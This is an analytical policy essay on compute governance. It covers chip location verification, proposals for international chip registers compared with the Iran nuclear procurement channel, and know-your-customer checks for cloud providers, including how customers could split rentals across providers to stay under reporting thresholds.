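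Congress is considering a bill that would make sellers keep track of exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a security mechanism for every covered chip sold abroad that can show whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

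The most demanding option is a location signal. In one common design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds can be at most 750 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network might be busy.

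Industry accounts conflict on whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him in private technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit commercially.

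Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who can predict an audit can prepare for it. The practice of nuclear inspectors supports the point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors give short notice so that a government can't clear out the evidence, and sample at random so that it can't know which items they will examine.

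### Proposals for an international register

Several researchers have proposed that governments register chips jointly or approve their sale. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt development of AI far beyond human ability. Each member would give a central technical body a register of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing their location, type, quantity and any serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and get the body's approval. By default, the body would approve sales between members and deny sales to outsiders. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either government could veto its decisions.

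*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a more gradual route to what it calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Makers and resellers would first report transfers to a registry, and each advanced chip could have its own digital identity. The next step would add random audits and records of who held each chip, and security features in the chips would come after that.

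Other proposals look more like export licensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two options: an international authority that would license chip sales to a shared list of countries, and a register of owners and locations that the parties to every sale would have to update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare chip factories' production records with customs papers and large buyers' purchase data. It suggests the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a possible model for the body in charge, but that group would be a weak model for inspections because its members coordinate their own licensing and have no common inspectors.

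Baker discusses the Iranian channel in a survey of nuclear agreements and calls it the deal's only "novel monitoring mechanism". He says it required Iran to notify the Security Council of its purchases and get approval, though in practice the seller's government had to apply. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Cold War export controls and several arms treaties as precedents for their rules on moving and selling chips, but do not cite the channel. Baker does not consider what the channel's record implies for chips. The comparisons that follow are inferences from that record, except where credited to these works.

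### A few makers and many resellers

The channel missed any sale that the seller's government did not submit. Such sales should be easier to detect at the source for AI chips, because a few companies dominate their production. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Baker also regards this concentration as a major difference from the nuclear case, where uranium, processing equipment and facilities are spread more widely.

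A register could therefore begin at a handful of factories. It would lose much of this advantage after the first sale, when chips pass to server builders, distributors and data centres. The Justice Department says companies have repeatedly bought American AI chips that then went to China. To follow chips that far, a register would need reports from small resellers, some of which would know little about the rules, just as some exporters had never heard of the procurement channel.

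China also makes some AI chips. A register that covered them would require inspections of Chinese factories, and China would have little reason to allow these unless American and Taiwanese factories were inspected on the same terms.

### How many decisions

Governments sent the channel 52 proposals in more than five years. According to PolicyRisk, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected one chip rule to add 375 licence applications a year, about seven times the channel's lifetime total.

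Makers sell millions of AI chips a year, but reviewers' workload depends more on the number of orders. Reviewing sales of a million chips would take 100 decisions if every buyer ordered 10,000 chips, but 10,000 decisions if every buyer ordered 100. The channel's working group received 13 proposals in its busiest half-year. With more staff, it might have coped with 100 decisions, but it could not have handled 10,000 without changing its method.

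Exempting small orders would reduce the workload, but it would also encourage buyers to split large ones. Scher and colleagues propose a presumption of approval for sales between members, which would remove part of the workload. Approving trusted buyers in advance would reduce it further, because most large orders come from repeat buyers. Neither method would have helped the channel much, since it had few repeat customers to trust and existed mainly to examine purchases by a government that the reviewers distrusted.

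### Keeping the list up to date

In 2019, one Council member's hold blocked updates to the channel's control lists, at a time when few governments were applying for approvals. AI chips change much faster than the goods on those lists, and the United States has been able to revise its chip controls several times since October 2022 because no other government had a vote.

An outdated nuclear list would mainly miss new goods, but an outdated chip list would gradually come to cover ordinary products as they passed the threshold (the fastest gaming cards already score above 4,800). It would also miss increasingly useful chips below the threshold, because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year.

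The draft treaty would let the head of the technical body change some limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could end it by refusing to approve it.

Another way to update a limit is to schedule changes in advance, as one American rule does. The rule helps chip factories decide which designs to treat as controlled, partly by counting transistors. The limit is 30 billion, and the rule provides for limits of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A treaty could schedule changes in the same way and require a vote to stop one, just as snapback required a vote to stop sanctions from returning. However, a schedule relies on a forecast, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong.

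### Rivals as reviewers

The channel's reviewers had to promise not to exploit the commercial information in proposals, but chip reviewers would face a much greater temptation to do so. From an application for 10,000 chips, a rival could learn when, where and by how much a company planned to expand. For a military buyer, the same details could be state secrets.

Reviewers of chip purchases would also have more reason to object than the channel's reviewers did. Britain stood to gain nothing commercially from denying a car plant in Tabriz a milling machine, but the United States and China each see the other's computing capacity as a threat. The Council refused only five of the channel's 52 proposals, which is poor evidence that governments would veto chip purchases as rarely. Even in the channel, the expectation of a refusal kept Kazakhstan's uranium sale from coming to a decision.

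A body that wanted to limit such objections could require several governments to agree before it blocked a sale. The nuclear deal used a majority vote for disputes over inspectors' access to suspect sites. China and the United States would probably resist, since each would want to be certain it could stop a sale it considered dangerous.

### Who would check the chips

Chips are easier to count than machine tools, and inspectors do not need to see every one. Baker describes a method in which inspectors choose serial numbers at random from a data centre's declared stock and ask the operator to produce those chips. If 500 of 10,000 declared chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 are missing, inspectors need to ask for about 300 chips to have the same chance.

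The method works only if someone makes the visit. A chip agreement could avoid this weakness of the channel by requiring a central inspectorate to make visits and funding it to do so. Scher and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for large groups of chips, including in-person inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

Hidden sites would be harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The serial-number check would show that chips had left the declared site, but not where they had gone. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find traces of uranium some distance from where it was enriched, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

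### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 10,000 H200s from an American supplier for at least $300 million. Under American rules, the supplier needs a licence from one government. Now suppose the order also has to go through a copy of the procurement channel, with the same six powers as reviewers and Malaysia in Iran's place.

The American government would apply, enclosing a certificate signed by the buyer and a Malaysian ministry. The application would have to name the model, the quantity and the exact data centre. If the company switched to a newer chip during the review, the government might have to start again. This would happen more often with chips than with milling machines.

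If nobody objected, the sale could clear in five to seven weeks. Ten weeks, the longest the rules allowed, is about 5% of the working life of a chip that lasts four years, but the company could shorten the effective delay by applying while it was still building the data centre.

The order would be most likely to stall in the first review, between the 20th and 30th working day. China might object because the data centre would serve American companies, or because the United States had refused to sell China better chips. Britain might object because it suspected that the buyer had a hidden Chinese owner. One objection would be enough to stall the order, and the objecting government could keep its evidence confidential.

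The United States and Malaysia could ask for a second review. The same seven governments would then have ten working days to reach consensus, so an order that China had blocked would fail again unless China changed its mind. The negative recommendation would go to the Security Council, where China could veto any attempt to overturn it. By then the United States would have spent ten weeks seeking permission for a sale that its own licensing office had approved, and it would be unlikely to stay in such an arrangement for long.

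If the order went through, the United States would be the only reviewer with the right to check the chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry would have promised that nobody would transfer them within the country without American consent. A buyer that resold 2,000 of them would break that promise, but the reviewers might never find out.

### Why the comparison may mislead

The channel bound only Iran, which was under sanctions and had a record of secret purchases. The reviewers wanted to watch Iran, and none of them had to submit their own purchases. Under a chip agreement between the United States and China, every reviewer would also be a buyer or a seller. If China blocked the Malaysian order, the United States could block the next Chinese one. The threat of retaliation might make both governments more careful with their vetoes, or it might stop all sales. The channel offers no evidence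 either way, because Iran had no comparable way to retaliate.

The small number of applications to the channel is also weak evidence of how many chip buyers would apply. Sanctions and cautious banks discouraged trade with Iran, whereas AI companies want as many chips as they can get and have few suppliers. If the main chipmakers refused to ship without approval, most buyers would have to apply.

The channel's rules offer more useful lessons than its numbers, because an agreement that copied the rules would have the same faults. The single veto would have blocked a contested sale to any buyer. The hold on the control lists had nothing to do with Iran's conduct, as far as anyone has said publicly, and the optional inspections would have been just as weak for a German buyer.

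Baker gives a reason not to dismiss a limited register on these grounds. The strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements all followed weaker ones, and he argues that an incomplete system for AI would make it easier to build a better one later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers less hope for shared export controls, because it describes no easy way to make them survive a member's later decision to break the agreement. The channel's record supports some of that doubt. It kept reviewing sales for three years after the United States left the nuclear deal, but it could not protect approved exporters from American sanctions.

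## Vetting access to cloud computing: a service with no shipment to check

A company that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. Cloud providers let customers run programs on distant machines over the internet and charge by the hour for each chip. The customer sends code and data and gets back a result, such as a trained AI model. The chips never move, so no airline or customs officer can spot a wrong code on the shipping papers, the way one did in 2011 with the frequency converter bound for Tehran.

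Renting is also faster than buying. A small customer can open an account and start work within minutes, while the procurement channel took 50 days on average to review a sale. The customer can then change the use just by loading a different program, without anyone outside noticing. A milling machine in Tabriz could also be switched from car parts to centrifuge parts, but that would take different metal, different tools and an operator who kept quiet.

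Renting benefits governments too. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporter cannot take back a chip it has shipped, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already knows how much computing each one uses. However, cutting off access does not recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

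### Checks borrowed from banking

Banks have to establish who their customers are, who owns them and whether their transactions look suspicious. An American executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers run similar identity checks on their foreign customers. Microsoft later called for know-your-customer checks on the users of powerful AI computing. Egan and Heim turned the idea into a detailed scheme.

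Under their plan, the government would set a threshold in total operations, at first around the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A customer expected to cross it would have to supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, the identity of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it, and the purpose of the computing. The provider would check the documents against official registers, then monitor the customer's usage, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end its access.

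Providers would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or those seeking far more computing than leading models need. They would also record refusals, which the procurement channel's application form had no space for.

Egan and Heim took two warnings from banking. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers also learned to split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected some cloud customers to split up their computing use in the same way.

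*Governing Through the Cloud*, a follow-up by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), proposed that providers also keep records, verify what customers had declared, and refuse computing to those who broke the rules. A technology company that used its own data centres would have the same duties, so that having no outside provider would not exempt it.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has not adopted general identity checks for foreign cloud customers. A second executive order, in October 2023, extended the planned checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services and called for reports on foreigners who train large AI models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 to carry out both orders, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed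 the rule as a proposal in May 2026.

In 2009 and again in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that supplying computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them.

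The Bureau narrowed that position in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that limit.

A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them, or face future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This know-your-customer duty is narrower than the one Egan and Heim proposed, because it mainly concerns the customer's nationality.

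One exemption depends on how the computing is used. A Chinese retailer or social media company can rent any amount of computing for a commercial system that recommends products or videos. The same chips could train a language model, so the provider has to know how the customer uses them, which is much harder to check than ownership.

The rule still works through the export or transfer of chips. A Chinese company renting chips in a Virginia data centre seems to fall outside it, because those chips have never left the United States. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would close this gap by letting the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of American technology over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself ban any rentals or require identity checks.

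The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), and it was still with the Senate banking committee in August (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). Supporters such as the advocacy group FDD Action argue that foreign adversaries should not be able to use over the internet technology they are barred from importing (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

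A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that reports a customer will probably lose its business, so voluntary reports are likely to miss misuse by the customers who pay the most.

The United States has also asked Chinese companies to police remote access. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. American officials are relying on a promise from the buyer's side, much as the channel's reviewers relied on end-use certificates.

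The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes. This duty falls on the model's developer, and the threshold does not require cloud providers to identify who rents their chips. China has no publicly known rule that ties customer checks to the amount of computing rented.

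### One customer, four providers

To find how much computing a customer has used, a provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time in seconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this formula for audits of cloud providers.

Take 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second. A customer uses them at 40% of capacity for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

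1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

Suppose the law requires checks at 10^24 operations. A single provider would see the customer cross the threshold on the 29th day. If the customer instead rents 250 chips from each of four providers, each provider records about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, or 26% of the threshold, which is too few to trigger the 50% warning. All four providers keep accurate records and obey the law, but none of them can tell that the customer has crossed the threshold.

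A regulator could make splitting harder by counting every rented hour as if the customer had used the chip at full speed. Each provider would then record 65% of the threshold and notice the customer. But the customer could spread the work over eight providers, which would reduce each provider's count to 32%.

Only a shared record would reveal a customer's total usage across providers. Providers could send each customer's usage to a government office, or use private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Egan and Heim warned that American competition law might restrict such exchanges between rivals, but they thought the problem was solvable because US authorities had already said that companies could share information about cyber threats.

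Even a shared record can show a customer's total use only if ownership checks identify which accounts belong to that customer. Otherwise, four shell companies with different owners on paper would look like four small customers. A large company whose departments rent separately might also cross the threshold without training any single large model, so a high total is a reason to ask the customer questions.

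Counting only the operations used for training would produce fewer false alarms, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the count would then depend on every provider correctly recognising training on its own machines. If customers can disguise training, the shared record will undercount it.

Egan and Heim expected practical obstacles to limit the splitting of jobs among providers. Developers prefer one large, closely connected group of chips, and anyone who wants thousands of them usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. That argument is sound for orders worth tens of millions of dollars but weaker for this example, where the whole job would cost $1.44 million, or $360,000 from each provider, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

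The American rule of November 2026 adds up the computing capacity of one data centre, or of several networked to work as a single system. Four unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H200s to the same Chinese company without reaching the limit, unless officials treated the arrangement as evasion. The limit also applies to capacity at any one time, regardless of how long the customer keeps the chips. At 40% use, 750 H200s would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 months.

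### A declared use and a place of use

The procurement channel covered services and finance connected with listed goods, so its designers knew that Iran could gain something useful without importing a machine. The published record contains little evidence of how well the channel handled such cases. Nearly all the early proposals were for goods, and the reports do not describe how anyone checked a service after approval. The closest parallel to cloud computing is the critics' worry about an Iranian delegation's visit to Russia, because any knowledge the delegation gained about centrifuges would have left nothing for an inspector to find.

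The channel's form required the exact place of use. For a machine tool, this was the most valuable information on the form, because an inspector could go to Tabriz, for example, and check whether the machine was there. A provider of rented computing already knows which building the chips are in. The uncertainty is about who is using them, and often about how many companies there are between the provider and the user.

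According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian firm YTL. If the report is right, a check on YTL's direct customer might have found only Speedmatrix. Egan and Heim wanted providers to look into onward renting where relevant, and the American rule also covers indirect access, but both work only if the middleman is honest or someone traces its owners. Malaysia was preparing an advisory for data centre operators in late November.

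A declared use is less informative for computing than for machine tools. A buyer who declared that a machine tool would make car parts ruled out most of what a centrifuge workshop would do, and a visitor could look for the parts, whereas a cloud customer who declares "AI research" rules out very little. A provider could ask for more detail, such as whether the customer would train a model or only run one, and how large the model would be, and then compare the answers with the customer's usage.

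Under the procurement channel, the seller's government had the right to check the goods after delivery. For cloud computing, most proposals would have the provider do the checking. The provider has better information than any government, but it is also paid by the hour for the use it is supposed to question.

### What could replace a visit

A provider can learn a good deal without reading its customers' data. The table draws on Egan and Heim and on Heim and colleagues.

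| Question | What the provider can tell without the customer's code or data |
|---|---|
| How much computing has the customer used? | A close estimate, from the chip type and the hours billed |
| Is the customer training a model or running one? | Often, from how the chips are connected and used |
| Who owns the customer? | Only as much as documents and registers reveal |
| What data went into the model? | Not at present |
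| Did the customer carry out a required safety test? | Not at present |

Software can help with the second question. Classifiers trained on power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers.

That figure is less impressive when few customers are training undeclared models. Suppose ten of a provider's 1,000 large customers are doing so, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time for both these customers and the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the ten, along with about 50 customers who had done nothing wrong. The provider would then have to question about 60 companies. A large business could manage that, but it could not safely cut them all off.

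The visit could be to the provider's premises instead of the customer's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. These would be better evidence than the job records in a Tabriz factory, because the provider creates them automatically for billing and the customer cannot easily alter them. If the provider were helping to hide the customer, they would be of little use, and a regulator would need an independent measure, such as the data centre's electricity use.

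*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers report each customer's total twice a year. A customer could finish the 30-day job in January and download the model months before the July report. A provider that monitored use continuously would catch this sooner, but only on its own service. Providers would have to update the shared record at least every few days to stop a job split between them while it was still running.

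Egan and Heim also wanted government investigators to spot-check the companies that rent the most computing. An investigator could cheaply expose a shell company by checking, for example, whether a supposed drug-research firm employed any chemists.

Heim and colleagues place some hope in confidential computing for the questions that providers cannot answer. It uses special hardware to hide a customer's data even from the provider. With more research, it might let a customer prove a particular fact, such as having run a safety test, without revealing the model. For now, providers sell it to customers who want privacy, and it makes a declared use harder to check.

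### Privacy and lost business

Customers pay cloud providers partly for discretion, and the most serious privacy objection is to monitoring customers' activity. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether automated content monitoring would be legal or commercially viable at the necessary scale. It also cites a think tank's view that even know-your-customer checks conflict with privacy rules.

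Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme relies on billing and technical data and concerns a small number of large corporate customers. European privacy law mainly protects people and puts fewer limits on information about companies. The reply is more convincing for chip-hours than for identity checks, because Egan and Heim's list includes owners' home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers. The law requires banks to collect the same details, so a cloud scheme would probably need a similar law and strict limits on who could see the files.

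Microsoft and Google rent computing to AI companies and also develop or sell AI themselves, so a start-up that has to explain a large training project to its provider may be describing it to a competitor. Cloud providers could promise not to exploit what they learn, as the channel's reviewers did for the proposals they read, but a rule requiring the statement of purpose to go directly to a regulator would protect the start-up better.

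i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for the internet infrastructure industry, had more practical complaints about the 2024 proposal. It told the Commerce Department that the proposal's definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope, that the proposal did not make clear what an adequate identity programme would involve, and that it ignored how little some providers could find out about customers. The last complaint is fair for a company that sells through resellers. It is also the best argument for making resellers do the checks, since a customer could otherwise avoid the checks by buying through one.

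The cost of vetting depends largely on the threshold. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they have to check millions of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim's threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover many more companies. The cost would also rise every year unless the government raised the threshold, though gains in training efficiency are a reason to lower it.

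The strongest commercial objection to strict checks is that customers can move to providers in countries without them, and those providers could advertise the difference. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services because they thought it would cost American firms business and encourage China to build its own capacity. Strict checks could have the same effects to a lesser degree.

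Egan and Heim therefore proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. Unlike the channel's working group, this body would not decide individual cases, so it could cope with thousands of customers and no member could veto a rental. Each government would enforce the standards on its own providers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cautions that such checks depend on providers cooperating with the authorities.

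China would be the hardest member to recruit. Alibaba and Tencent are among the world's largest cloud providers, so customers could easily avoid a shared record that didn't include them. But Egan and Heim wrote their list of warning signs chiefly with China in mind, and several of the signs concern ties to a "country of concern". The Chinese government would be very unlikely to ask its own companies to apply that list.
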